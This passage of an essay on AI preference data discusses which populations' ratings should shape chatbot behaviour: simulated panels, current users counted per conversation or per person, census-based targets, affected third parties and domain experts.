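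Another option is to have a language model predict what absent groups would choose. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) finds that fitting predictions to survey answers brings them closer to the answers of real population groups, but warns that the surveys go out of date. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites evidence that models can match a population's average answer while understating the differences within it. A simulated panel of older users could therefore be much more uniform than real older users.

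### Whose preferences should count

The weighting formula requires each group's share of the target population, so someone has to choose that population first. Election law defined the target population for the Xbox researchers. Sana and colleagues chose US adults, and HUMAINE used the US and UK censuses, but people in many other countries use the same models.

Current users have a strong claim because they receive the replies, and developers can reach them. But counting them could mean giving equal weight to each person or to each conversation. If enthusiasts in the running example hold 45 times as many conversations as other people, the right figure for A is 60% per conversation and 34% per person. A company might reasonably use the 60% figure to set a default reply length. Counting only current users also ignores people who left, or never came, because they disliked the way the model writes.

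The argument for counting all citizens is stronger when a model's behaviour affects public life, for example when it describes candidates in an election. A census also gives developers a published target that they can't adjust to suit themselves. But using a census means asking people who have never used chatbots to judge details of how a chatbot should behave, and it leaves open which country's citizens should decide.

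A chatbot's reply can affect people who neither read nor rate it. When someone asks for help with a message to an ex, the ex has an interest in the answer, as do job applicants when a manager asks a chatbot to compare them. Reweighting users' votes can't represent these people, because a user of the same age and sex isn't in their position. Developers would have to consult them separately or protect them with rules that users' votes can't override.

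Informed contributors have the best claim to judge replies that can be factually wrong. A pharmacist's view of a dosage should count for more than a representative sample's, but expertise is a weaker reason to let pharmacists decide how warm a chatbot should sound or what it should say about religion. A single vote between two replies often covers both the dosage and the tone, so developers would need to ask about them separately before giving each question to a different group.
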